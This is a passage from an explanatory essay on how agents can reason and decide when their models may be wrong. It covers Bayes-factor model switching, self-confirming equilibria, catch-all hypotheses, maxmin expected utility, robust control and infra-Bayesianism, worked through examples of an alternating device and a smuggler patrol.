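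This works well for a single startling event but less well for a long record, because any particular long record is improbable. Model C, in which each reading differs from the one before with probability 0.9, is nearly right about the device, but it gives the actual sequence of 100 readings a probability of only about 1 in 68,000. An agent that applied a threshold of 1 in 1,000 to the whole record would reject C.

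Ba (2021, *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*) studies a rule that avoids this by comparing two models. The agent acts on one and keeps the other as a rival. After every outcome, it calculates the Bayes factor and switches models if the factor favors the rival by more than a fixed threshold. It switches back if the factor later favors the original model by the same margin. An improbable record counts against the working model only if it is more probable under the rival. Ba mentions 20 as a possible threshold, since statisticians often treat a Bayes factor of that size as strong evidence.

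Once someone proposes C, the agent with the device needs only six readings to reach that threshold. Those readings have probability 0.24³, or about 0.014, under A and 0.5 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.295, under C. The Bayes factor is therefore just over 21, up from 9.5 after five readings. The 16-nat rule in Friston and colleagues' work is far stricter. A nat is a unit of evidence on the natural logarithmic scale, and 16 nats amount to a Bayes factor of nearly 9 million. The agent would need 28 readings to reach that Bayes factor for C over A.

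### Checking as often as one likes

If an agent runs an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate after every reading and gives up its model at the first failure, it will eventually reject even a true model.

An agent can use *e-values* to test a model after every reading, for as long as it likes, and still limit the overall risk of a false alarm. An e-value is a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the model is true. The agent can get one by betting against the model. It starts with one imaginary unit of money and, before each reading, bets some or all of what it has on the result, at the odds the model implies. If the model is true, these odds are fair and no betting strategy makes money on average. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of the agent's money ever reaching 20 units is then at most 1 in 20. So if the agent rejects the model only when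 its money reaches 20 units, the risk of ever rejecting a true model is at most 5%.

The Bayes factor of C over A equals the capital of a bettor who splits each stake between the outcomes 0 and 1 in proportion to the probabilities C assigns them, so Ville's guarantee applies to a threshold of 20 on that Bayes factor. If the working model has free parameters, the guarantee holds on average over its prior. The bettor must place each bet before seeing the result, so an agent that thought of C only after studying 100 readings couldn't count those readings. On the device, though, it would need only six new ones to pass 20.

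Other ways of scoring models have no such guarantee. *Online Appendix for "Robust Misspecified Models"* (Ba, 2025) considers an agent that scores each model by its best-fitting parameter values, ignoring the prior. This agent eventually switches from even the true model to a rival flexible enough to imitate any record, however high the threshold for switching. The Bayes factor prevents this because it penalizes complexity.

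### When the right model changes

Testing a model against its whole history can make an agent slow to react. Suppose the device alternates for 100 readings and then, with no outward sign, starts producing independent readings that are 1 with probability 0.4. Model A is now exactly right, but C has built up a Bayes factor of about 10²⁶ over A. It takes roughly 110 more readings to cancel that lead and favor A by 20 to 1. During that time the agent keeps betting that each reading will differ from the last and loses about 16 units.

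Checking only the latest 20 readings would detect the failure much sooner. C predicts about 17 changes in those readings, but the altered device produces about nine, which is six standard deviations fewer.

Kummerfeld and Danks (2013) argue in *Model Change and Methodological Virtues in Scientific Inference* that such changes are common, because every model leaves out factors that could come to matter. For years, the right model of penicillin and staphylococcus was that the drug reduces the infection. Doctors then used so much penicillin that resistant strains spread, and the effect weakened. A model with a single variable for all staphylococcus could not represent the spread of resistant strains.

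Kummerfeld and Danks call a method *diligent* if its errors stay within a bound when the right model changes. They prove that no diligent method can also be consistent, which means certain to settle on the right model if that model never changes and the data never run out. The device suggests why, since an agent that can always change its mind after 20 readings will sometimes get 20 misleading ones and abandon C, even if C is true forever. Statisticians usually regard consistency as a minimum requirement, but an agent in a changing environment may do better to give it up.

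Kummerfeld and Danks's main example of what is at stake is the collapse of the North Atlantic cod fishery in 1992. Fishery scientists could not count the cod, and controlled surveys by research trawlers were reliable but expensive, so they relied mostly on the catches that commercial boats reported. Reported catches track the stock only as long as the relation between stock and catch stays the same, and the scientists assumed that it would. By the time Kummerfeld and Danks wrote, the cod population was below 1% of its original size.

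### Wrong models that pass every test

All these tests use data that the agent collects, and what it collects depends on how it acts. In *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), an earlier draft of her paper, Ba describes an investor who is extremely pessimistic about the stock market. Suppose, for example, that a safe asset pays 3 a year and the best share averages 6, but in the investor's model no share can average more than 2. He puts everything in the safe asset. He knows of a rival model that is correct, but it also predicts 3 a year from the safe asset. Each payment therefore leaves the Bayes factor unchanged, so he never switches, no matter how low his threshold is.

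Extreme optimism corrects itself. If an investor's model assumes that every share returns at least 8 on average, he buys shares and gets lower returns than he expected. A slightly less optimistic model fits those returns better and eventually passes the threshold.

A wrong model can survive even when informative data keep arriving. In another of Ba's examples, an artist chooses an effort level of 0, 1 or 2. His average revenue is (effort + talent) × demand, and the three levels cost him 0, 1.5 and 5. His talent is really 1 and demand is 2, so his best choice is effort 1, which gives an average profit of 4 − 1.5 = 2.5.

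Suppose he is sure that his talent is 2 and wants to learn the demand. Sales fall short of what he expected, and he blames the market. He therefore puts in less effort, which makes his overestimate of his talent matter more, so he blames the market even more. He ends up at effort 0, convinced that demand is 1. His model then predicts revenue of (0 + 2) × 1 = 2, which matches his actual revenue of (0 + 1) × 2 = 2. If demand were 1, doing nothing would be his best choice. He loses half a unit every period and no longer sees any evidence against his model.

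An artist who is sure that his talent is 0 fares better. At effort 1 he earns 4 and concludes that demand is 4, which makes effort 2 look best. At effort 2 he earns 6 and concludes that demand is 3, which makes effort 1 look best. He alternates between the two efforts, and no single value of demand fits the sales from both. A correct rival model therefore eventually replaces his, however reluctant he is to switch.

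Game theorists call the overconfident artist's situation a *self-confirming equilibrium*. His actions are best given his beliefs, and his beliefs correctly predict the results of those actions, though they may be wrong about the results of actions he doesn't take. Ba's main theorem is that a model can persist against every rival, including the true one, if and only if it supports a self-confirming equilibrium that an agent using only this model could settle into. "Can persist" means that, for some prior over the model's parameters, there is a positive chance that the agent eventually stays with the model forever.

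An agent can keep a wrong model forever only if its actions settle into a self-confirming equilibrium. Suppose the rival is the true model. Whenever the agent takes an action whose results its own model mispredicts, the evidence shifts toward the true model on average. If this never stops, the Bayes factor grows past any threshold. So an agent that never replaces its wrong model must eventually take only actions whose results the model predicts correctly. These actions are also the best ones according to the model, which makes them a self-confirming equilibrium.

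Such an equilibrium is also enough for the agent to keep its model. If the agent's prior is concentrated near the belief that supports the equilibrium, the agent can play it from the start, and its model then predicts almost as well as the truth. A rival model can predict much better than the truth only by luck. Ville's inequality limits how likely that is. With a threshold of 20, a given rival has at most about a 5% chance of ever getting far enough ahead to make the agent switch.

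The theorem holds for any threshold above 1, so stubbornness affects which priors let a model survive, but not which models can survive. Under some technical conditions, a model persists against every rival exactly when its prior assigns a total probability of at least 1 divided by the threshold to the parameter values that support such equilibria. With a threshold of 20, the overconfident artist needs to start with only a 5% probability that demand is 1.

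This condition can favour a wrong model over a correct one. A correct model with many parameters spreads its prior thinly, while a crude wrong model may have only a few parameter values, all of which support an equilibrium. In one of Ba's applications, people who do not fully recognise the bias in the media they follow replace a more complex, correct view of politics with a simple two-sided one.

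Ba shows that when a model has no such equilibrium, a rival very close to it can always beat it, for instance one that mixes a little of the truth into each of the original model's predictions. An agent that considers only minor revisions can therefore still leave a bad model, provided that it may revise in any direction. If the agent insists on keeping some assumption, such as that it is at least as able as its teammate, a larger number of wrong models survive.

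Predictive checks don't help inside a self-confirming equilibrium, because the data there match the model's predictions exactly. To find the error, the agent has to try an action that is wasteful according to its model. If the overconfident artist tried effort 1 for a while, his model would predict revenue of 3 and he would earn 4. Raising his estimate of demand to 4/3 would explain the 4, but it would also imply that effort 0 earns 2.67, when it actually earned 2. Ba's agent never runs this experiment, because it chooses actions on the assumption that it will keep its current model. Friston and colleagues' agent might, since it values actions that help it tell apart the models it is considering. The device doesn't pose this problem, because its readings are the same whether the agent bets or not.

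### Too many rivals

Considering more rivals can drive an agent away from the truth. In an example in Ba's appendix, the agent starts with the true model, in which 22 outcomes are equally likely. It compares this model with 22 rivals, each of which makes a different outcome nearly certain. Whichever outcome occurs first, the Bayes factor in favour of the rival that predicted it is about 21. With a threshold of 20, the agent switches to that rival.

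The agent then never switches back. Every rival model exaggerates the probability of one costly outcome, so the agent pays a small fee to take an alternative action. All the models agree about that action, so no further evidence can distinguish them, and the agent pays the fee forever.

This can happen whenever the number of rivals exceeds the threshold plus one. Ba also proves that a threshold higher than the number of rivals restores her main theorem. The reason is again Ville's inequality, by which each rival has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever getting 20 times ahead by luck. The chance that any of ten rivals does so is therefore at most 10 in 20, but for 22 rivals the individual bounds add up to more than 1, so they guarantee nothing.

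An agent that generates its own candidate models could easily consider thousands, which would make a threshold of 20 far too low. Multiplying the threshold by the number of candidates has the same effect as dividing a fixed amount of prior probability equally among them. To that extent, an agent that tests and replaces its models still needs something like the prior that this approach was meant to avoid.

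### Possibilities that nobody had considered

An agent can't switch models until somebody thinks of a rival. It could allow for models nobody has thought of by reserving some probability for "none of the above", which philosophers call the *catch-all hypothesis*. Gelman and Shalizi reply that this is more than a small fix. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and the catch-all doesn't specify one.

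In the device example, the catch-all's final probability depends heavily on the missing number, the probability it assigns to the observed readings. Suppose the agent initially gives the catch-all 1% and splits the rest equally between A and B. If the catch-all makes every sequence of 100 readings equally likely, its probability rises to about 13%. If it instead gives the alternating sequence even one chance in a billion, the catch-all becomes practically certain.

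Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed a version of the catch-all that does not need this number. In their *open-minded Bayesianism*, the agent leaves the probability of the data under the catch-all undefined. It can then work out how probable A is relative to B, but not how probable either is overall. When someone proposes C, the agent takes C's prior out of the catch-all's share and updates it on all the past readings, as if C had been on the list from the beginning. Old evidence can therefore support a new theory. The agent still has to decide how large a share C should get and watch for theories built to fit the old evidence.

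When an agent uses Bayes' rule to eliminate a possibility, the remaining ones keep their relative odds. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed *reverse Bayesianism* (2013), which requires the existing possibilities to keep their relative odds when the agent adds a new one. If A had probability 0.6 and B had 0.4, and the agent gives a new possibility C 0.2, then A falls to 0.48 and B to 0.32, so the odds between them remain 3 to 2. The rule doesn't determine how much probability C should get.

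Anna Mahtani objected that the result depends on how the agent describes the old possibilities. In her example, a guest is staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. The guest hears someone singing in the shower and thinks it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. At this point, "Bob" and "a tenant" describe the same possibility. Then it occurs to the guest that there may be another tenant. If the odds between Bob and the landlord stay even, the odds between "a tenant" and "the landlord" must shift towards a tenant, because the singer could also be the other tenant. The guest can keep both sets of odds fixed only by giving the other tenant zero probability of being the singer. An agent using reverse Bayesianism therefore needs a way to choose which descriptions should keep their odds, which amounts to choosing an ontology.

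Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson objected more broadly that a new idea can be relevant to the old possibilities. In the patrol example, suppose the agent thinks the next landing is equally likely to be north or south. It then considers the tide for the first time and realises that boats cannot reach the south dock at low tide. If half of all landings take place at low tide, and the docks are equally likely otherwise, the probability of north should rise from 0.5 to 0.75. The odds between north and south should therefore go from even to 3 to 1, even though both were already on the list and no new landing has occurred. The agent has to work out what the new idea implies for everything it believed before, and it cannot do that by applying a rule about ratios.

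An agent can also allow for possibilities it has not thought of without assigning them a probability. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) describes an agent that has a prior over a set of models, suspects that the true model is missing, and hedges against that possibility. The suspicion fades while some model explains the past well. The agent may end up maximising expected utility in the ordinary way, preparing for the worst case, or alternating between bold and cautious behaviour, depending on how quickly unexplained evidence makes it dissatisfied and whether the true model is missing. Faced with the device, such an agent could become wary enough to stop betting on 0 without ever having thought of C.

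## Act on what holds across a set of models

An agent with two models of the alternating device, A and B, can work out each bet's expected value under both. To average the two values it needs weights, and it may have no good reason to choose any particular ones. Economists call this *Knightian uncertainty*. The agent can do without weights if it keeps every model it cannot rule out and takes the action with the highest *lower expectation*, which is the expected value under the model least favourable to that action.

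### Maxmin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, turned this idea into a theory of rational choice. They start from a thought experiment Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Two urns each hold 100 balls, each red or black. One urn holds 50 of each colour, and nobody knows the mix in the other. A person wins $100 for correctly naming the colour of a ball drawn at random. Many people do not mind which colour they bet on, but would rather bet on the urn whose mix is known. No probabilities fit these preferences, because red and black would each need a probability below one half in the unknown urn.

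Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people know too little about the unknown urn to form a single prior, so they consider a set of priors instead and value a bet at its lowest expected utility over the set. If the set covers everything from 40 to 60 black balls, a bet on either colour is worth $40, compared with $50 for the known urn.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive their rule from conditions on preferences, as Savage did for expected utility. They weaken the condition called independence. Under standard independence, someone who prefers one act to another must keep that preference when a coin toss may replace either act with the same third act. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third act has the same outcome in every state, because mixing with other acts can provide a hedge. For example, a person who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on wins half the time, whatever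 the unknown urn contains. The coin-toss bet is therefore worth $50, although a bet on either colour alone is worth $40, whereas standard independence would require all three to be worth the same.

They also assume uncertainty aversion, which means a mixture of two equally good acts is never worse than either. These assumptions, together with routine conditions such as transitivity and continuity, hold exactly when a person ranks acts by their minimum expected utility over some closed, convex set of probability distributions. (A convex set contains every weighted average of its members.) Philosophers and statisticians call such a set of distributions a *credal set*.

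The rule also explains the patrol's coin toss. Suppose the patrol admits every possibility about where the smugglers will land, including that they respond to its plan. The lower expectation for watching the north dock every night is then zero catches, while tossing a coin catches half the landings on average, wherever they occur. The patrol reaches the game theorist's answer without modelling the smugglers' aims. If it knew that at least 60% of landings would be in the north whatever it did, it would watch the north dock every night.

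### Betting on the device

For the alternating device, the set contains model A, which assigns probability 0.4 to a 1, and model B, which assigns it 0.7. A correct bet wins 1 unit and a wrong bet loses 1.2 units.

| Action | Expected value under A | Expected value under B | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on 0 | 0.12 | −0.54 | −0.54 |
| Bet on 1 | −0.32 | 0.34 | −0.32 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

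The agent declines every bet and breaks even, as the stacking agent did. It can do this only because declining is allowed. If it had to bet each time, its best choice would be to pick a side by coin toss, and it would lose an average of 0.1 per reading.

Breaking even is a poor result on a device this regular. An agent that knew the exact rule would win all 100 bets and finish 100 units ahead. Adding model C, which assigns probability 0.9 to a change, doesn't help, because enlarging the set can never raise an action's lower expectation. After a 0, a bet on 1 is worth 0.78 under C, but its lower expectation is still −0.32 because of A. The averaging agent, by contrast, made a large profit from C despite giving it a tiny prior weight.

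Suppose the agent drops a model once the Bayes factor favoring the best model over it passes 20. With C in the set, the agent drops A and B by the sixth reading and wins the remaining 94 bets. Without C, it drops B at the 37th reading, because B fits worse than A. It then puts all its weight on A, which is also wrong, so it bets on 0 every time and loses 7.4 units over the remaining 63 readings.

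### Doubting every model in the set

The agent went wrong because it could express doubt about which of A and B was right, but not the possibility that both were wrong. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, separate these two kinds of doubt. In their example, a government must set climate policy using several climate models and suspects that none is exactly right. They call these models *structured* because someone has a substantive reason for proposing each one. They also consider a much larger collection of *unstructured* models, which are probability distributions with no scientific motivation that represent ways the structured models could be wrong.

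Their method builds on work by the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who adapted it from robust control, the branch of engineering concerned with controllers that still work when the model of the machine is somewhat wrong. Hansen and Sargent's agent has one reference model *q*. It considers every other distribution *p*, but adds a penalty for the distance between them, and values an action at

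min over *p* of { E*ₚ*[*u*] + λ × KL(*p*, *q*) }

Here E*ₚ*[*u*] is the action's expected utility under *p*, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of *p* from the reference model *q*. The number λ sets the penalty for departing from *q*. A small λ makes the agent guard against large errors in *q*, while an infinite λ makes it trust *q* completely.

Suppose the agent has only model A left and λ is 5. The distribution that minimises the expression gives a 1 probability 0.51 instead of 0.4. This changes the expected value of a bet on 0 from 0.12 to about −0.12, and the penalty adds back about 0.12, so the bet is worth almost nothing. At any λ below about 4.9, the agent declines to bet even though A is its only model.

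The minimum has a simple formula, −λ ln E*_q*[*e*^(−*u*/λ)], so the agent never has to search through the unstructured models. If a quadratic measure of distance replaces KL divergence, the value of a modest bet becomes its mean under *q* minus its variance divided by 2λ. The agent in effect marks down risky actions. With a single reference model, it makes exactly the same bets as someone who fully trusts the model but dislikes risk.

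Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues extend the criterion to a set of structured models by measuring the penalty from the one nearest to *p*. They call the unstructured models a "protective belt". The set represents doubt about which structured model to use, and λ doubt about all of them. When λ is infinite, the unstructured models no longer affect the choice, and the rule becomes Gilboa and Schmeidler's.

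A maxmin agent is therefore less cautious than it looks. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues show that, among agents who follow their criterion, the maxmin agents are exactly those who always prefer one action to another if it has a higher expected utility under every one of their structured models. This is why a maxmin agent bets on 0 when only A is left. An agent with a low λ declines that bet, but it does not ignore A completely. If it had to bet, it would still prefer 0 to 1, because the prizes are the same and a 0 is more likely under every model in its set.

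The agent still has to choose λ, and the device shows how much can depend on that choice. Lanzani's agent adjusts its level of concern based on the evidence.

### Why updating a set is difficult

An agent that plans ahead has a further problem. Suppose the patrol has a lookout, and half of all nights are foggy. On clear nights, an honest lookout always spots the boat and the patrol catches it, but a bribed lookout never reports anything. On foggy nights, the lookout is useless and the patrol has to choose a dock. The agent has two models, Honest and Bribed, and no basis for judging which is more likely. Under Honest, 80% of landings in fog are at the north dock, and under Bribed, 40% are. Before nightfall, the chances of a catch are as follows.

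| Plan for fog | Under Honest | Under Bribed | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch north | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Watch south | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.3 |

The agent plans to watch the south dock if fog comes. Then fog does come, and it updates each model by Bayes' rule. Watching north now succeeds with probability 0.8 under Honest and 0.4 under Bribed, so its lower expectation is 0.4. Watching south succeeds with probability 0.2 or 0.6, so its lower expectation is 0.2. The agent abandons its plan and goes north, although it has learned nothing it hadn't allowed for. (If it could toss a coin for the dock it would do that, which also departs from the plan.)

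The reversal happens because the agent has forgotten the clear nights. Under Honest, those nights went so well that Honest was never the worst case for either plan. When the calculation leaves them out, Honest becomes the worst case for watching south.

Economists encountered this problem before AI researchers did. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) note that an agent maximising expected utility under one prior sticks to its plans if it updates by Bayes' rule. They study which update rules would make an agent with maxmin preferences do the same.

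### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced *infra-Bayesianism* in 2020 as a theory of learning for agents whose hypothesis class does not contain the true environment. It grew out of Kosoy's research agenda on AI alignment. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* is an introduction to the theory. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a compact version of the mathematics and the first working agent.

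An infra-Bayesian agent attaches two numbers to each probability distribution μ in its set, a scale *s* and an offset *b*, neither of them negative. The combination is an *affine measure*, or a-measure. If *f* is the return the agent would get from each possible history, the a-measure gives it the value

*s* × E_μ[*f*] + *b*

The agent's whole belief is a set of a-measures, called an *infradistribution*. The lower expectation of *f* is the smallest value that any a-measure in the set gives *f*. The agent chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation.

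When the agent observes something, it multiplies the scale by the probability that μ gave to the observation and restricts μ to the histories that are still possible. It then adds to the offset the amount that the ruled-out histories were contributing to the total value.

In the patrol example, both models start with scale 1 and offset 0. Fog has probability 0.5 under each, so both scales fall to 0.5. Clear nights contributed 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 under Honest and nothing under Bribed, so Honest's offset becomes 0.5 and Bribed's stays at 0. Watching south is now worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.6 under Honest and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 under Bribed. These values are the same as in the original plan, as are those for watching north, so the agent still prefers south.

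In general, moving value from ruled-out histories into the offset leaves each a-measure's total for a given plan unchanged. The lowest total is therefore unchanged too, and the plan that was best beforehand is still best. The agent then rescales its beliefs so that a certain return of 0 has lower expectation 0 and a certain return of 1 has lower expectation 1. For the patrol, this doubles every figure. The agent applies the same shift and factor to all the a-measures, so the ranking of plans does not change.

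The agent needs both numbers. The scale records how well each model predicted the observation, which is what Bayes' rule uses. But with the scale alone, a model that predicted badly would have a small scale and so a low value for every action, and the agent would tend to treat it as the worst case. The offset prevents this by keeping the value the model assigned to what didn't happen.

To maintain this consistency when it updates, the agent has to know what it would have gained on histories that are no longer possible. As a result, two infra-Bayesians with the same prior and the same evidence may reach different beliefs if their goals differ, which cannot happen with two Bayesians.

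### Hypotheses that leave things open

An infra-Bayesian agent can combine hypotheses in two ways. In a *classical mixture*, it weights the hypotheses and averages them, as in ordinary Bayesian reasoning. In a *Knightian mixture*, it puts all their a-measures into one set, without weights, and applies the worst-case rule to that set. If every hypothesis is a single distribution and the agent uses only classical mixtures, it behaves exactly like a Bayesian.

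A hypothesis can also describe only part of the world. For the device, one such hypothesis is that each reading differs from the one before with probability at least 0.9, with everything else left open. Betting on a change is then worth at least 0.78, whatever else is true of the device. This is how the theory deals with misspecification, since an agent too small to model its whole world may still describe part of it accurately.

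Kosoy and her colleagues aim to guarantee that an agent eventually does as well as the best value that a correct partial hypothesis secures. The simplest setting is a *bandit* problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several arms, like those of slot machines, and learns from the payouts. Researchers measure the agent's *regret*, the amount by which it falls short of a benchmark such as the best available policy. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives an algorithm for learning set-valued hypotheses about the arms, with upper and lower bounds on regret. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the approach to sequences of decisions. Some of its hypotheses predict the outcome of only one recommended action in each state and allow any outcome from the others.

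### The 2026 implementation

Aryal and colleagues built an agent that stores an infradistribution as a finite list of a-measures. The agent needs to store only the corners of the set, just as vertices are enough to describe a polygon, and updating never creates new corners. At each step, the agent calculates the lower expectation of every policy in a list of policies, acts on the one with the highest value, and updates.

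The first test checked that an agent with a single a-measure matches a Bayesian agent. The two agents' results were identical in four two-armed bandit problems.

In Aryal and colleagues' next experiment, an unknown and possibly hostile process resets the chances of a reward before every pull. The agent knows only that the chance is between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. It always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. In the worst case it misses out on 0.3 per pull, while an agent that always pulls arm 1 can miss out on 0.5. The researchers compared this agent with Bayesian agents that were each certain the two chances sat at particular ends of their ranges, and some of those chose arm 1. They acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the ranges would also choose arm 2.

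The most informative test has two arms and a possible trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm is which, but none to whether the world is safe or risky, which it treats as Knightian uncertainty. Aryal and colleagues compared it with greedy Bayesian agents, which always take the action with the highest expected reward, and with Bayesian agents that use Thompson sampling.

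| Actual chance of a risky world | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 40 |
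| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior, and far better than either Bayesian with a badly wrong prior. It does much worse than the Bayesians when most worlds are safe. The figures fit runs of 100 pulls in which each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to the agent's regret. A median regret of 39.6 therefore means that the agent pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100, even though it had found out which arm was better.

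Aryal and colleagues also tested their agent on Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1, and an opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so taking only the opaque box is better when α exceeds 0.55. The agent made the better choice at every accuracy they tried. An agent following causal decision theory would take both boxes, because its choice can no longer affect what is in them. The result did not depend on worst-case reasoning, since the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start. It succeeded because it evaluated whole policies and allowed for the predictor's response to them.

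The implementation handles only a finite number of outcomes and only *stateless* problems, in which an action does not change the situation the agent faces next. It therefore does little to test the update rule's main advantage, keeping long plans consistent. The agent's regret also grows in proportion to the number of steps. Aryal and colleagues leave larger hypothesis classes and continuous states to future work.

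### Is worst-case reasoning too timid?

Suppose an action loses 0.01 under one model and gains 1,000 under another. Its lower expectation is −0.01, so a maxmin agent that can decline will do so, which few people would call prudent. Savage proposed a less cautious rule, minimax regret, under which the agent minimises the most it could lose, under any model, by not choosing the best action. Here that is 1,000 if it declines and 0.01 if it accepts, so it accepts. Minimax regret can also lead the agent to decline. On the device, the largest regret per reading is 0.34 for declining, 0.44 for a bet on 1 and 0.88 for a bet on 0, so the agent again declines.

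The economist Klaus Nehring agrees with Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein that theories of ambiguity aversion fail to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational. In his view, a rational agent that cannot settle on probabilities should look for robust choices, and has no reason to avoid ambiguity for its own sake. He adds that robust choices depend on which options are available and can legitimately break the usual rules of consistency.

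Infra-Bayesians reply that their agent does not prepare for every imaginable disaster, because it can put weights on its hypotheses. Suppose it gives weight 0.95 to the hypothesis that the device's readings change at least 90% of the time, and 0.05 to the hypothesis that anything could happen. The lower expectation of betting on a change is 0.95 × 0.78 − 0.05 × 1.2, or about 0.68, so it bets. In a Knightian mixture of the same two hypotheses, the lower expectation would be −1.2, and it would decline. In a classical mixture, a hypothesis under which the agent is doomed whatever it does doesn't affect its choice, because it lowers the value of every action equally. This is a good answer to the charge of timidity, but it relies on weights, which the agent was supposed not to need.

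### Which models belong in the set?

A more serious objection is that the agent's decision depends heavily on which models it admits. It will bet on a 0 from the device only if every model in its set gives a 1 a probability below about 0.4545, so adding a single model at 0.46 stops it from betting. In a Bayesian average, a model with a thousandth of the weight would hardly matter, but an agent using a set without weights must either include a model fully or leave it out.

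Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem shows that a person whose preferences satisfy the axioms acts as if they had a particular set of probability distributions, and that this set is unique unless they are indifferent between all acts. But the set is derived from the person's preferences, so the theorem can't tell an agent that is still forming its preferences which distributions to include. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also count distributions just outside the set, with a small penalty, but they take the set itself as given.

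Sometimes the known facts determine the set of models, and the set then represents the agent's knowledge better than any single prior could. For example, someone who has counted 40 black and 40 red balls in an urn of 100 knows that between 40 and 60 are black, but has no comparable basis for a prior over the numbers in that range. The bounds in Aryal and colleagues' experiment with the hostile process were of this kind.

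The trap experiment favored the infra-Bayesian agent because its set of models included the risky worlds, while the misinformed Bayesians had a bad prior. If its set had contained only safe worlds, it would have chosen the higher-reward arm, as they did. The first loss of 1,000 would then have had probability zero under every model in the set, and neither Bayes' rule nor the infra-Bayesian update is defined after such an observation.

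## Fit the formalism to the purpose by judgement

Whether an agent weighs models, tests them or guards against the worst of them, somebody still has to choose which models to list, which features to check or how large a set of models to allow. A fourth group of writers think people have to make this choice by judgement, because no master formalism ranks the others. A theorist can prove what follows within probability theory or game theory, but whether the patrol should treat the smugglers as a loaded coin or as an opponent depends on the patrol's purpose and what its officers know about smugglers.

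### Consistency in a large world

Binmore asks why anyone should want the consistency that Savage's postulates require. Physicists know that quantum theory and relativity contradict each other where they overlap, but they keep both because each predicts accurately in its own domain. They weigh consistency against accuracy, which Savage's theory leaves out. A roulette player who feels lucky can satisfy every postulate while betting on probabilities that have nothing to do with the wheel.

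In Binmore's reading of Savage, consistency matters because of the work a person does to reach it. Suppose Alice starts with gut feelings. She imagines each way events might unfold and asks what she would believe afterwards. Her answers will probably clash, so she adjusts them, trusting some more than others, until they fit together. A single prior will then generate all of them through Bayes' rule. At this point the rule is only a book-keeping tool that saves her from memorising every answer. Savage similarly revised his own answers to a puzzle about gambles, set by the economist Maurice Allais, when he learned that they were inconsistent.

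Consistent beliefs are therefore a sign that Alice has thought everything through, which she can do only in a small world. If she just picks a prior and updates it, her beliefs will be consistent even though she hasn't done that thinking. When something happens whose implications she never examined, she would be foolish not to think again, and she may then change her beliefs in ways that violate Bayes' rule. Binmore remarks that nobody would say Newton should have explored the possibility that speeds near that of light do not simply add.

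Binmore also sketches what Alice could do next. Suppose the patrol gives a north landing probability 0.7 and then discovers that some smugglers use submarines. Its old beliefs don't fix a probability for a submarine landing in the north, but only limit it to between 0 and 0.7. Binmore proposes valuing bets on such new events by an average of the two bounds.

Binmore compares economists who apply Savage's theory everywhere to people who apply Euclid's geometry to the whole earth. A triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator, 90 degrees of longitude apart, has angles that add up to 270 degrees instead of 180. A surveyor measuring a field can ignore the earth's curvature. Binmore likewise thinks Bayesian decision theory is arguably as good a modelling tool as any. He doesn't object to statisticians whose priors have worked well on similar problems, or to game theorists,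 since a game is a small world almost by definition.

Experiments show that people often violate Savage's postulates. Defenders usually answer that this has no bearing on how people should choose, but Shafer replies that Savage's case for the postulates relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted. In his view, people construct their probabilities, preferences and small worlds as they analyse a problem, so the analysis is only as good as its analogy with a game of chance. The analogy works well for a patrol against smugglers who follow a habit, but poorly if the smugglers are watching the patrol, because a roulette wheel does not react to how players bet.

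### Green cheese on the moon

David Chapman, who has a doctorate in AI from MIT, writes about this kind of judgement on his website, Meaningness. In *Rationality, rationalism, and alternatives*, he uses *rationality* to mean systematic, formal methods, and *meta-rationality* to mean informal reasoning about which methods to use in a particular situation and how. He thinks formal methods are hugely valuable and that people should use them often, but that they are unlikely ever to be enough on their own and that no single method is always the right one. In another chapter, he applies this to probability, which he calls indispensable in many technical fields but not a complete theory of uncertainty, let alone of rationality, since theoretical physicists, for example, work mainly with differential equations.

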